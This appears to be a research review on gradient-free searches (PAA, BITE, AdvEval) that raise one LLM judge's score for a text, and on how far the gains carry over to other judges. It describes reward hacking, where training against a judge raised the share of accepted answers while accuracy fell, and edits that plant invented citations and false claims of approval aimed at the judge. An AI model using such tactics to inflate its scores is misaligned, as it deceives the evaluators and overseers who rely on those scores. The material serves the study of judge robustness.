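# Optimising a single text against one LLM judge without gradients, and how far the gain carries to other judges

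## LLM judges and what it means to optimise one text against them

An LLM judge is a large language model that has been prompted or trained to score texts or choose between them. Developers use such judges where no simple program can check an answer, such as to rank chatbots, to supply the reward signal when training new models and, in trials, to review scientific papers. Anyone who can query a judge repeatedly can also optimise a text against it by rewriting the text many times, having the judge score each version, and keeping the one that scores highest. This raises the score from that judge, but the rise is often smaller when a different judge scores the finished text, and researchers disagree about why.

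### What a judge receives and returns

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 papers, write a judge as a function R = P(X, C). X is the set of samples to evaluate. C is the context, which can include instructions, criteria and worked examples. R is the result: a score, a ranking, a choice or a written rationale. When X holds one text, the judging is pointwise and the judge scores that text on a scale. When X holds two, it is pairwise and the judge picks the better one. (With more than two texts the survey speaks of listwise judging, which plays little part in this subject.)

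In practice the function is a prompt with blanks in it. The pointwise example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has blanks for a question and one response, and asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The pairwise example has blanks for a question and two responses, and asks which response is better. Some prompts also supply a reference answer. Others are much simpler. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave each judge a maths problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and asked only for a yes or no on whether the final answer was right.

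In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) turn pairwise verdicts into numbers by scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1, or by using a five-point scale from +2 to −2 where the benchmark has five possible verdicts. They run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because a judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first.

A reward model is similar to an LLM judge. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes it as a function that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses to output a single number. It usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data instead of a prompt. It can still both score a single response and choose between two, since comparing their numbers yields a preference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one term for both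 reward models and LLM judges. The difference between them is small for search.

A judge's output is a draw from a probability distribution, which matters for search because the same text can get a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next. Yang and colleagues define a judge this way, as a function that maps a question and an answer to probabilities over the possible labels. Anyone with access to those probabilities can remove the noise by computing the expected score, as Liu and colleagues do over the digits 0 to 9. Otherwise, they have to average the scores from repeated calls.

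### Leaderboards, training and paper review

Pairwise judging is central to collecting preference data, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise judging suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading against a rubric.

Leaderboards use both. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a pairwise example, GDPval-AA v2.1, which has 220 knowledge-work tasks that require models to deliver finished files. A panel of judges compares the models' work in pairs, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first version used a single LLM judge, and the company switched to a rotating panel of three in June 2026 to reduce the influence of any one judge. Such a change helps only to the extent that the judges' errors differ, which is disputed in the research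 on transfer.

In training, the judge's score serves as the reward. Liu and colleagues work in domains where no program can verify the output. They mostly use pointwise scores because pairwise comparison adds a lot of computation to their training algorithm.

Paper review is the most discussed use of LLM judges and the least settled. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system at the AAAI-26 conference wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. The system replaced no human reviewers, and its reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors at AAAI-26 therefore had no AI score to raise, and experiments on AI reviewers have to construct one. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) gave commercial models the instructions that five conferences write for human reviewers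 and used the final rating as the score. Yang and colleagues also attack a reviewing judge. They assume a review platform that many venues share and that an author can query repeatedly, which they describe as a potential future setting. We can learn something from these results about how judges behave, but much less about what authors can do at conferences today.

### Searching over one text with nothing but the scores

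Black-box access to a judge means seeing its outputs but not its weights or gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term query access for an attacker's ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. It separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker obtains the model's confidence values, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker gets only the final label. LLM judges fit this division awkwardly. A pointwise judge that prints a 6 has, strictly speaking, returned only a label, but the labels are ordered, so a search can use them to look for texts that score higher. A pairwise judge that prints "lose" gives a search far less information, since a much improved text may still lose.

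Access to a judge can be as ordinary as using its public interface. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial judge on Alibaba Cloud this way.

Gradient-free search is the natural method under these conditions. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change the output, and computing one requires the weights. Without a gradient, the searcher generates versions of the text, usually with a second language model (the helper model), has the judge score them and keeps the best. The query budget is the number of times the search may use the judge, and it varies widely between studies. Yang and colleagues allow 25 interactions per answer, citing the price of calls and providers' rate limits. Kaneko's settings (32 rounds, eight candidates a round, eight scores per candidate) come to about 2,000 scores per paper.

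Both studies do per-instance optimisation, which means they run a separate search for each text. Kaneko looks for a paraphrase of a paper's abstract that raises that paper's rating. Yang and colleagues apply stylistic edits to one answer at a time, using a bandit algorithm (a rule that learns from earlier results which option to try next) to choose the edits. Each search produces one text, and its wording may not help any other text.

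Both also require the rewritten text to keep its meaning. Kaneko's reason is that if a search is allowed to change a paper's claims, a higher score could be the right score for what is now a different paper, and so would not reveal a flaw in the judge.

### Gradient attacks, universal attacks and training against a judge

Several other procedures raise a judge's score, and the literature often discusses them together with per-instance search. Evidence about one procedure does not necessarily apply to another.

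Gradient attacks need a model with open weights. For each position in a string, the attacker computes which substitutions would most improve some objective, tries the promising ones and repeats. This search can be run separately for each text. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) applies a gradient attack to an AI paper reviewer and optimises a new string for every paper. Whether a method uses gradients is therefore separate from whether it works per instance. An attacker who lacks the target judge's weights can run the gradient search on an open model and submit the result to the closed judge.

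A universal attack is one phrase or string meant to raise the score of any text it is added to. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader term, functional attack, for anything an attacker optimises over a set of data "rather than per data point". The attacker searches for the phrase once and can then reuse it without querying anything. The search need not use the judge's gradients. One of the seven optimisation methods that Li and colleagues compare builds a universal phrase from the probabilities of an attack model. Of the other six, three rely on black-box feedback from the judge, one needs output probabilities, and two optimise on open or stand-in models.

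Training a model against a judge changes the weights of the model that writes, which shifts all its future answers. The judge can stay a black box because the gradients run through the model being trained. Using small models from 2024, Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge as its only source of reward. Over 150 training steps, the share of its answers to unseen problems that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 93%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 44%. The same training with actual correctness as the reward raised accuracy by about five points. The wrong answers that were accepted were fluent. In one, which a stronger 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

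Each step takes eight answers to each of eight problems, so 150 steps use 9,600 scores, spread over about 1,200 problems. This spread probably matters for transfer, because a model in training learns what scores well across many prompts, whereas a search over one text can settle on a wording that scored well once. Liu and colleagues found that habits a model had learned against one judge could also get high scores from judges not used in the training, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws of a judge a model in training learns to exploit. Both studies concern learned habits, so they don't establish how much of the gain on a single optimised abstract or answer would survive a change of judge.

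### Measuring transfer

Call the original text x0 and the optimised text x*. The target judge, A, is the judge whose scores guided the search. The second judge, B, took no part in it and scores the finished text. A(x) and B(x) are the scores the two judges give to a text x. (Yang and colleagues use other names: their "source judge" is A, and their "target judge" is B.)

The transfer success rate is the share of texts that succeeded against A and also succeed with B:

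transfer success rate = (number of texts that succeed with both A and B) / (number of texts that succeed with A)

Yang and colleagues count a text as successful with a judge if its new score is strictly higher than its old one. For A, this means A(x*) > A(x0), and likewise for B. Other studies define success differently. In Li and colleagues' pairwise tests, an attack succeeds only if a deliberately poor answer beats the reference answer, which is much harder than gaining a point.

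Retained gain measures size:

retained gain = (B(x*) − B(x0)) / (A(x*) − A(x0))

A ratio of 1 means that B's score rose as much as A's, and 0 means that B's score did not change. A negative ratio means that B scored the optimised text below the original. If the judges use different scales, such as a nine-point and a five-point scale, the rises have to be converted to a common scale before calculating the ratio. For a set of texts, dividing B's average rise by A's average rise is safer than averaging the individual ratios, because a single text on which A's score barely changed can produce a very large ratio.

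Suppose both judges score from 1 to 9:

| Judge | x0 | x* | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| B (second) | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The retained gain is 0.6 / 2.0, or 0.3. The same text counts as a full success under the transfer success rate because B's score went up.

### What happened to the rest?

In the example, the search raised the text's score by 2.0 points on judge A and 0.6 points on judge B. The 1.4-point difference could come from quirks in how A scores, luck in selection, or something else.

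Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that each judge has its own stylistic preferences, so a search that follows judge A's scores fits the text to preferences that judge B does not have. Another possible explanation is statistical: A's scores vary from call to call, so keeping the highest of many scores means keeping some that were high by chance.

Other explanations concern the 0.6 gain that remained under B. Kaneko attributes surviving gains to weaknesses that language models share, so some of the changes that exploited A's weaknesses also raise B's score. The search may also have improved the text, raising B's score for the same reason it would raise a careful human reader's. Finally, some of the apparent disagreement between studies may come from how they measure transfer, since the same result can count as a success or as a 70% loss.

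These answers can all be true at once. A two-point rise can come partly from luck, partly from A's particular preferences, partly from a weakness the judges share, and partly from better writing. Most of the dispute is about the proportions.

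## How the search raises a text's score without gradients

The published gradient-free searches all run the same loop of proposing versions of a text, scoring them and keeping the best. They differ mostly in how they use earlier scores to choose what to try next.

### Resampling without feedback

The simplest method is best-of-n resampling. The helper model rewrites the original n times, the judge scores every rewrite, and the search returns the one with the highest score. The helper model does not use earlier rewrites or their scores, so the loop runs only once.

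Keeping the best of several rewrites works whenever the rewrites differ in score, but larger gains soon require far more queries. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 8 rewrites will on average score about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 about 2.8, so doubling that gain takes 32 times as many queries. The method is also limited to the kind of rewrite that the helper model would write anyway.

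Kaneko's experiments on AI paper reviewers included a baseline close to best-of-n, in which the helper model wrote as many paraphrases of each abstract as in the full method but received no scores. This baseline raised the average rating by only 0.2 to 0.5 points under the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI review forms.

### Showing the helper model earlier scores

The full method, the Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack (PAA), passes the scores to the helper model. It rewrites only the abstract, which keeps the search small, but the judge reviews the whole paper each time. One search runs like this:

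1. The helper model writes eight paraphrases of the abstract (K = 8).
2. The search discards any paraphrase that changes the meaning too much or reads unnaturally.
3. It inserts each remaining paraphrase into the paper, and the judge reviews that version of the paper eight times (N = 8). The average of the eight ratings is the paraphrase's score. (The very first batch gets only one rating each.)
4. The helper model receives the original abstract, eight earlier paraphrases and their scores, and a request for a new paraphrase that is likely to score higher. It writes eight of these.
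5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 32 rounds (T = 32), and the search returns the highest-scoring paraphrase from any round.

Step 4 relies on in-context learning, where the helper model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The helper isn't told what raises the judge's score, so it has to infer this from the difference between the paraphrases that scored well and those that didn't. In the paper's main text, the eight examples are the previous round's paraphrases, but in the pseudocode they are the eight best so far. The second version is safer because a good paraphrase stays in the prompt until the search finds eight better ones.

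Step 2 applies two automatic filters. The first checks meaning with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. The new text must have a similarity of at least 0.85 with the original. The second checks fluency with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The new text's perplexity can be at most 1.2 times the original's. Without such filters, a search can easily change what the paper claims. Human annotators found that PAIR, an older search method with no such constraint, often did this.

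Averaging eight ratings lets the search detect smaller improvements. ICLR's ratings move in steps of two points, so a slightly better abstract will usually get the same rating as before. An average of eight ratings moves in steps of 0.25.

It also accounts for much of the compute. Each paper takes about 2,000 reviews, which is 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048, plus eight for the first batch, minus those that the filters avoid. For each review, the judge reads a full paper and writes a full review. The 128 test papers from one conference therefore take about 262,000 reviews for each combination of helper model and judge. Kaneko considers 2,048 calls acceptable by the standards of the field, since GCG, a well-known gradient attack, needs around 250,000 passes through a model.

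The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2024 or 2025. The helper models were the same three plus the open-weight models OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The table gives the average rating before the search and the range of averages after it. The averages after the search varied with the helper model and with whether it received the full paper or only the abstract.

| Review form | Scale | Original | After PAA |
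|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2025 | 1–5 | 2.1 | 2.8–3.8 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML 2025 | 1–5 | 1.9 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR 2025 | 0–10 | 4.2 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI 2025 | 1–8 | 3.0 | 4.4–5.7 |

These are large gains for a change to one paragraph. With the best helper model, the average NeurIPS rating doubled. But the conferences had accepted none of the test papers, and the AI reviewer had rated them all below half of the maximum, so their ratings had a lot of room to rise. We can't tell from these results how much PAA could raise a rating that is already high.

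The choice of helper model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the highest average at two of the five conferences and tied with GPT-4o at a third, while Gemini 2.5 came first at the other two. Qwen 3 produced the lowest average at three, and its gains under the ACL and NeurIPS forms were not statistically significant. Part of this difference may come from self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own text, since Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 never served as judges and so could not benefit from it. A stronger model may also be better at working out from eight examples what a judge rewards.

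### Learning which edits a judge rewards

BITE, the method of Yang and colleagues, takes that task away from the helper model. A separate algorithm picks one of eight fixed edits, and the helper model only carries it out. The edits come from earlier research on the biases of LLM judges:

- make the tone more cheerful
- add a citation
- pad the text with redundant wording
- claim that other people agree
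- add a loosely related fact
- apply Markdown formatting, such as bold type or headers
- restructure the answer as JSON, a data format
- add an emoji

At least two of the eight edits can add false claims, although Yang and colleagues describe all eight as preserving the meaning. The citation edit invents a book, and the edit that claims agreement can include a statement that earlier evaluators rated the answer highly. A false statement addressed to the judge is closer to prompt injection than to style. In the paper's own check, GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit preserved the meaning on a scale from −1 to 1, giving padding 1.00 and the added citation 0.72. Some of BITE's gains may therefore come from false claims, and the average rises don't separate these from the effects of style.

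The search keeps a pool of up to three answers, starting with only the original. In each of 25 rounds, it draws one answer from the pool at random, chooses an edit, and has the helper model apply it and the judge score the result. The reward for that edit is the new answer's score minus the score of the answer that was edited. The new answer then joins the pool, and if the pool now holds four answers, the search removes the one with the lowest score. Edits can therefore accumulate. For example, a padded answer may later gain a header and then an emoji.

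The bandit algorithm that chooses the edit has to divide a limited number of tries between the edit that has worked best so far and edits that might work better. BITE uses a standard one called LinUCB. In every round it computes a value for each edit b and picks the edit with the highest value:

value of b = x·θ_b + α √(x·M_b⁻¹x)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a list of numbers that represents the question and the current answer. A small language model produces it, and texts with similar content get similar lists.
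- θ_b is a list of weights, one for each number in x, that the algorithm has learned for edit b. The product x·θ_b is its prediction of how much the edit will raise the score.
- M_b is a matrix that records where the search has already tried edit b. It starts as the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ with each try. The square root is large if the search has rarely tried the edit on similar texts, and it shrinks as the tries add up.
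- α sets how much weight the algorithm gives to that uncertainty. At α = 0 it would always pick the edit with the best prediction and might never discover a better one.

After each round, the algorithm updates the weights of the edit it used. It multiplies each past x by the score change that followed, sums the results to get the vector v_b, and sets θ_b = M_b⁻¹v_b. This is ridge regression, which fits a linear model while keeping the weights close to zero until there is enough data to justify larger ones.

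### One round with invented numbers

The rule becomes much simpler if x stays the same throughout the search. This is nearly true in practice, because the edits leave most of the content alone. With the same small language model that BITE uses, the representations of the first and final answers had an average similarity above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. If x is constant and has length 1, then after n tries that changed the score by a total of R points, the value of an edit is

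R / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1)

The first part is the average score change, shrunk towards zero. The second is a bonus that starts at α and falls to 0.71α after one try and 0.58α after two.

Suppose that α is 1, the original answer scored 6, and three rounds have passed. In the first, an emoji left the score at 6. In the second, Markdown lowered it to 5. In the third, padding the version with the emoji raised it from 6 to 7. The pool has room for only three answers, so the 5 has dropped out and the scores in it are 7, 6 and 6. The algorithm starts round four with these values:

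| Edit | Tries | Total change | Prediction | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Emoji | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Markdown | 1 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the search randomly draws the original answer, which scored 6. Padding has the highest value, so the helper model pads the original, and this time the judge gives the result a 6. The search has now tried padding twice for a total change of +1, and padding's value falls to 1/3 + 1/√3 = 0.91. That is below the 1.00 of the untried edits, so the search will try one of those in round five. The answer that scored 7 is still the best so far.

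The example also shows that the algorithm can learn little, because over 25 rounds it tries each of the eight edits only about three times on average, and each try yields one noisy score. The search doesn't rescore answers drawn from the pool, so an answer that got a 7 by luck keeps that score. Unsurprisingly, picking edits at random did nearly as well as the algorithm in Yang and colleagues' tests.

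They do prove a guarantee for their version of LinUCB. It concerns regret, which is the total number of points lost by not choosing the best edit in every round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

dK√T + ζdKT

where d is the length of x, K is the number of edits, T is the number of rounds, and ζ measures how far the judge departs from the linear formula. The first term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks in a long search. But the language model that BITE uses produces lists of 384 numbers, which makes the first term 384 × 8 × 5 = 15,360. A search of 25 rounds on a nine-point scale can't lose more than 200 points in the first place. The theorem is about long searches and has almost nothing to say about this one.

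### How far BITE raised the target judge's score

Yang and colleagues tested BITE on questions from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with five judges from 2024 and 2025. They compared it with three methods originally developed for jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules. In PAIR, a helper model repeatedly revises a text in response to feedback. TAP does the same but explores several branches at once and drops the weak ones. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best texts of each generation. Each method had 25 interactions with the judge. The table gives the average rise in score.

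| Target judge | BITE | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.69 | 1.49 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.66 | 1.17 |

BITE ranks first with every judge, although its lead over PAIR is tiny with DeepSeek-R1. The budget of 25 evaluations favours BITE, because AutoDAN normally uses around 6,400 by Kaneko's count. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which method works best when queries are scarce, but not about which would do so with a larger budget.

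The paper summarises these results as a rise of one to two points on a nine-point scale. The purely pointwise results are higher, with the average score rising from 6.4 to 8.5 on AlpacaEval and from 6.1 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard, close to the maximum of 9. The averages in the table are probably lower because they also include pairwise tests, which are scored only from −1 to +1 or from −2 to +2. In the pairwise tests on AlpacaEval, the average verdict rose from −0.83 to +0.27. Ignoring ties, the answers went from winning about 9% of their comparisons to about 63%.

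On Arena-Hard, pointwise scores rose by 3.8 points on objective questions and by 2.3 on subjective ones, even though one might expect style to matter less when the question is factual.

Changing the helper model made little difference. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, pointwise scores rose by 2.69 points when Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model from 2024, applied the edits, and by 2.87 when GPT-4.1 Nano did. The choice of helper mattered more in PAA, probably because almost any model can add a header when told to, whereas PAA's helper has to work out what the judge scores highly.

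Working without gradients didn't put BITE at much of a disadvantage either. Yang and colleagues compared it with JudgeDeceiver, a gradient attack that was given full access to three small open-weight judges and 600 optimisation steps. In 25 rounds, BITE produced a larger gain with Llama 3 8B (1.48 against 1.00) and a slightly smaller one with Qwen3 8B (1.91 against 2.00). With a version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, BITE gained 2.00 and JudgeDeceiver gained nothing. The paper's explanation is that JudgeDeceiver optimises for the first words of the judge's response, and a reasoning model's response doesn't start with the verdict. This doesn't affect BITE, which uses only the final score.

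BITE's gains were less even in the paper-review experiment, which used a benchmark called MLR-Bench:

| Target judge | Initial score | After BITE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.44 | 2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 7.63 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.38 | 0.48 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.67 | 0.24 |

Llama's and o3-mini's scores started high, which left less room for improvement. Qwen's score started at about 6 and rose by only half a point, so a high starting score can't explain its small gain. Qwen had been the easiest judge to move on the chatbot benchmarks, so how far a search can raise a score apparently depends on the task as well as the judge.

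It is also unclear which text BITE edited here. The main text presents the experiment as a warning about authors who inflate the scores of their submissions. But according to the appendix, AI models wrote papers, the team generated reviews of them, and BITE then edited the reviews. If the appendix is right, the experiment shows that the style of a review can change the score a judge assigns, but not that authors can get a higher score by restyling a paper. PAA did edit the papers, so it is the better evidence that they can.

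### Searching for disagreement instead of a high score

PAA and BITE both try to raise A(x) and leave open what other judges will make of the result. An older method has a second judge's opinion built into its goal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, introduced AdvEval to find texts that an automatic evaluator gets badly wrong. To find bad texts with high scores, it maximises

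feedback(x) = A(x) − α·G(x)

where G(x) is the score from a stronger reference judge that stands in for human opinion. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and α is a weight that Chen and colleagues set to 1. To find good texts with low scores, the search swaps the signs. The reference judge was PaLM 2 or GPT-4, both from 2023, and G(x) is the average of eight ratings.

The rest resembles PAA. The helper model receives the ten versions with the highest feedback so far, in ascending order, and writes new ones, within a budget of 300 queries. A bad text with a high score counts as a success if the reference judge scores it below 30 and the target judge scores it more than 40 points higher.

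AdvEval's feedback for a candidate text is the gap between the target judge's score and the reference judge's score. For example, if one candidate reply in a dialogue gets 95 from the target judge and 90 from the reference judge, its feedback is 5. If another gets 85 and 20, its feedback is 65. AdvEval keeps the second reply, whereas a search based only on the target judge's score would keep the first.

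By this standard AdvEval worked very well on the evaluators of its time, which included older metrics and small LLM judges. It found bad texts with high scores in 92.5% of attempts for dialogue replies, 92.7% for generated questions and 58.8% for summaries. But these figures don't measure how well gains transfer between judges, because the search discards texts that both judges rate highly. The reference judge rejects the final text because the search selects for that. The success rates also depend on the reference judge being right. In a manual check, human annotators agreed with its good-or-bad label for only 72% to 78% of AdvEval's texts, depending on the task.

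In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the reference judge from the feedback, so that the search pursued only the target judge's score, as PAA and BITE do. The success rate for bad dialogue replies on one dataset fell from 96% to 6% with an evaluator called UniEval, and from 88% to 4% with Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model. They explain that the search soon reached its score threshold and stopped. The helper model had quickly found replies that the target judge scored highly, but the reference judge usually didn't score them low enough to count as successes. This suggests that a search for high scores doesn't immediately find texts that only one judge scores highly, at least when it starts from a poor text that is easy to improve.

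### Genetic search and the RobustJudge comparison

Other searches put no limit on what they add to the text. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve inserted strings meant to override the judge's instructions. The attack succeeded in 43% of attempts with Claude 3 Opus and 74% with Gemma 3 4B. An attempt counted as a success if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. Because the search doesn't reword the text, these rates are better evidence of resistance to prompt injection than of how the models judge writing.

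Li and colleagues compared AdvEval, PAIR and TAP in their test framework, RobustJudge. The most detailed results come from 30 translation tasks, scored from 1 to 10 by judges from 2023 and 2024. With Openchat-3.5, the judge in their main experiments, PAIR raised the average score by 6.8 points, AdvEval by 4.3 and TAP by 1.4. Across five judges, PAIR's average gain ranged from 4.4 to 7.5 points. These gains are much larger than BITE's, but the attacker could insert anything into the response, including instructions to the judge. BITE started from good answers and had to keep most of their content.

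RobustJudge also tries to correct for real improvements in the text. It subtracts the change in BLEURT from the change in the judge's score, and counts an attack as successful if the result is positive. BLEURT is an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference translation. The correction is sensible, but the published numbers look wrong. With Openchat-3.5 as the judge, the correction is 2.6 points for all three methods, although they produced different texts and should have changed the quality by different amounts. The uncorrected rises are therefore easier to interpret than the success rates, which range from 73% to 87% with that judge.

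In both this comparison and Yang and colleagues', TAP gains less than PAIR with every judge, even though TAP is the more elaborate method. A likely reason is the small query budget. Li and colleagues also limited the number of iterations to save costs, and a search that divides a few queries among several branches can't develop any of them very far.

The gains also shrink when the same judge compares the text with a good reference answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, PAIR raised the pointwise score by 4.4 points on average, but its texts won none of their pairwise comparisons, and AdvEval's won 12%. A text can gain many points and still rank below a competent answer, and the reference gives the judge something to check the text against.

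## The view that the gains exploit one judge's peculiar tastes

Yang and colleagues argue that the gain is lost with other judges because judges differ in their stylistic preferences. The search fits the text to the target judge's mix of preferences, which they call its "vulnerability fingerprint", so some of the changes have no effect on a second judge's score and others lower it.

The evidence for this view comes from the BITE searches on chatbot answers. A regression estimated what each of the five judges rewards, and each judge then scored answers that the search had optimised against the other judges.

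### What each judge rewards

For the regression, Yang and colleagues measured 18 stylistic features of the answers, such as length in tokens, reading difficulty, the number of list items and the number of emojis. They then fitted this model separately for each judge:

Δs = β₀ + β₁Δf₁ + … + β₁₈Δf₁₈ + ε

Δs is the difference in score between an edited answer and the original, Δf₁ to Δf₁₈ are the differences in the 18 features, and ε is the part of Δs that the features don't explain. A positive β means that answers with more of that feature tended to gain more from that judge, with the other features held constant.

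Length and italics had strong positive coefficients for all five judges. Special characters had coefficients of about +0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but negative ones for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A search against Gemini would therefore tend to keep versions with more special characters, which would lower the text's score with o3-mini.

Yang and colleagues go too far in saying that such opposing preferences prove that models have developed idiosyncratic biases. Their table defines only ten of the 18 features, and special characters are not among them. If the count of special characters includes the asterisks that mark italics or the braces in JSON, it overlaps with other features in the regression. A regression can then give one of the overlapping features a negative coefficient even if adding that feature would not lower the score by itself. The threshold for including a coefficient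 (p < 0.05) is also less strict than it looks, because each search produces 25 versions of the same answer and an ordinary regression treats them as independent.

### Re-scoring the answers with other judges

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues took the final answers from successful searches against each judge and had the other four judges score them.

They report that the success rates between different judges were low, and conclude that the search exploits features of the particular judge rather than universal biases. It's hard to say how strongly the rates support this, because the paper gives all 20, one for each ordered pair of judges, only in a heatmap image. "Low" could mean that almost nothing transferred or that nearly half of the answers did.

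Answers optimised against Qwen3-235B often succeeded with other judges, but those optimised against other judges rarely succeeded with Qwen. Overall, transferred answers succeeded most often with DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues suggest that some models inherited Qwen's preferences by training on its outputs.

### Why different tastes cost part of the gain

A simple geometric model shows how much a difference in taste can reduce the gain on a second judge. The model assumes that each judge's score changes linearly with the features of the text. If e is the list of feature changes an edit makes, and w_A and w_B are the weights that judges A and B give those features, then the edit changes A's score by w_A·e and B's score by w_B·e.

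The search needs some limit on how much it can change, so let e have length 1. The edit that raises A's score most then points in the same direction as A's weights:

e* = w_A / |w_A|

With judge A, this edit gains |w_A|. With judge B, it gains

w_B·e* = |w_B| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. The retained gain is therefore (|w_B| / |w_A|) cos θ. It depends on how similar the judges' tastes are (cos θ) and on how strongly B reacts to style compared with A.

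Take an invented case with three features:

| | Length | Special characters | Italics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | |
| B's weights | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Best edit for A | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.42 | |
| Gain with A | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Gain with B | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The edit that gains 0.72 points with judge A gains 0.39 with judge B, so about 55% of the gain carries over, nearly all of it from the change in length. If the search can't change the length, the best edit uses only special characters and italics. It gains 0.39 points with A and loses 0.05 with B, a retained gain of about −13%.

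If two judges' weights are unrelated, even if not opposite, cos θ will be close to zero on average, and so will the gain with B. But if the judges share one strong taste, most of a gain can carry over even if they disagree about everything else.

Real judges are probably not linear, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The first extra paragraph may raise a score more than the fifth. If so, the gains from length would come early in the search and later gains would come from features that raise only judge A's score, so the share of the gain that transfers to other judges would fall as the search went on. Yang and colleagues re-scored only the final answers, so we can't tell from their test whether this happened.

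### The asymmetry is hard to explain with fixed weights

Under the linear model, a search against A changes B's score by |w_B| cos θ, and a search against B changes A's score by |w_A| cos θ. The angle is the same in both directions, so the two changes have the same sign. They can differ in size, and the larger one should occur with the judge that reacts more strongly to style.

Qwen doesn't fit this. Its scores rose more than any other judge's when BITE searched against it directly, so answers optimised against other judges should also have fooled it easily, but it was hard to fool. DeepSeek-R1 is also hard to reconcile with the regression. Its coefficient for special characters has the opposite sign to Gemini's and Qwen's, yet it was the easiest second judge to fool. A taste for special characters therefore can't be the main cause of the transfer rates.

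Part of the asymmetry may come from how the test selects answers. The rates for each target judge cover only the answers that succeeded with that judge, so the set of answers differs between target judges. If the searches against Qwen succeeded on answers that the other judges had also scored low, the other judges' scores would have had more room to rise.

### Is the taste for length universal?

The regression contains evidence against this view. If all five judges reward length and italics, gains from these features should transfer, as they do in the invented case. Yang and colleagues call the preference for these features near-universal, but they also describe the attacks as highly specialised. Both can be true only if much of the gain comes from other features, or if the judges differ a lot in how strongly they reward the features they share.

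Experiments with other judges suggest that the preference for length is less universal than it appears. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Soumik also tested pairs with identical content in Markdown and in plain prose. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or Markdown version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

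| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

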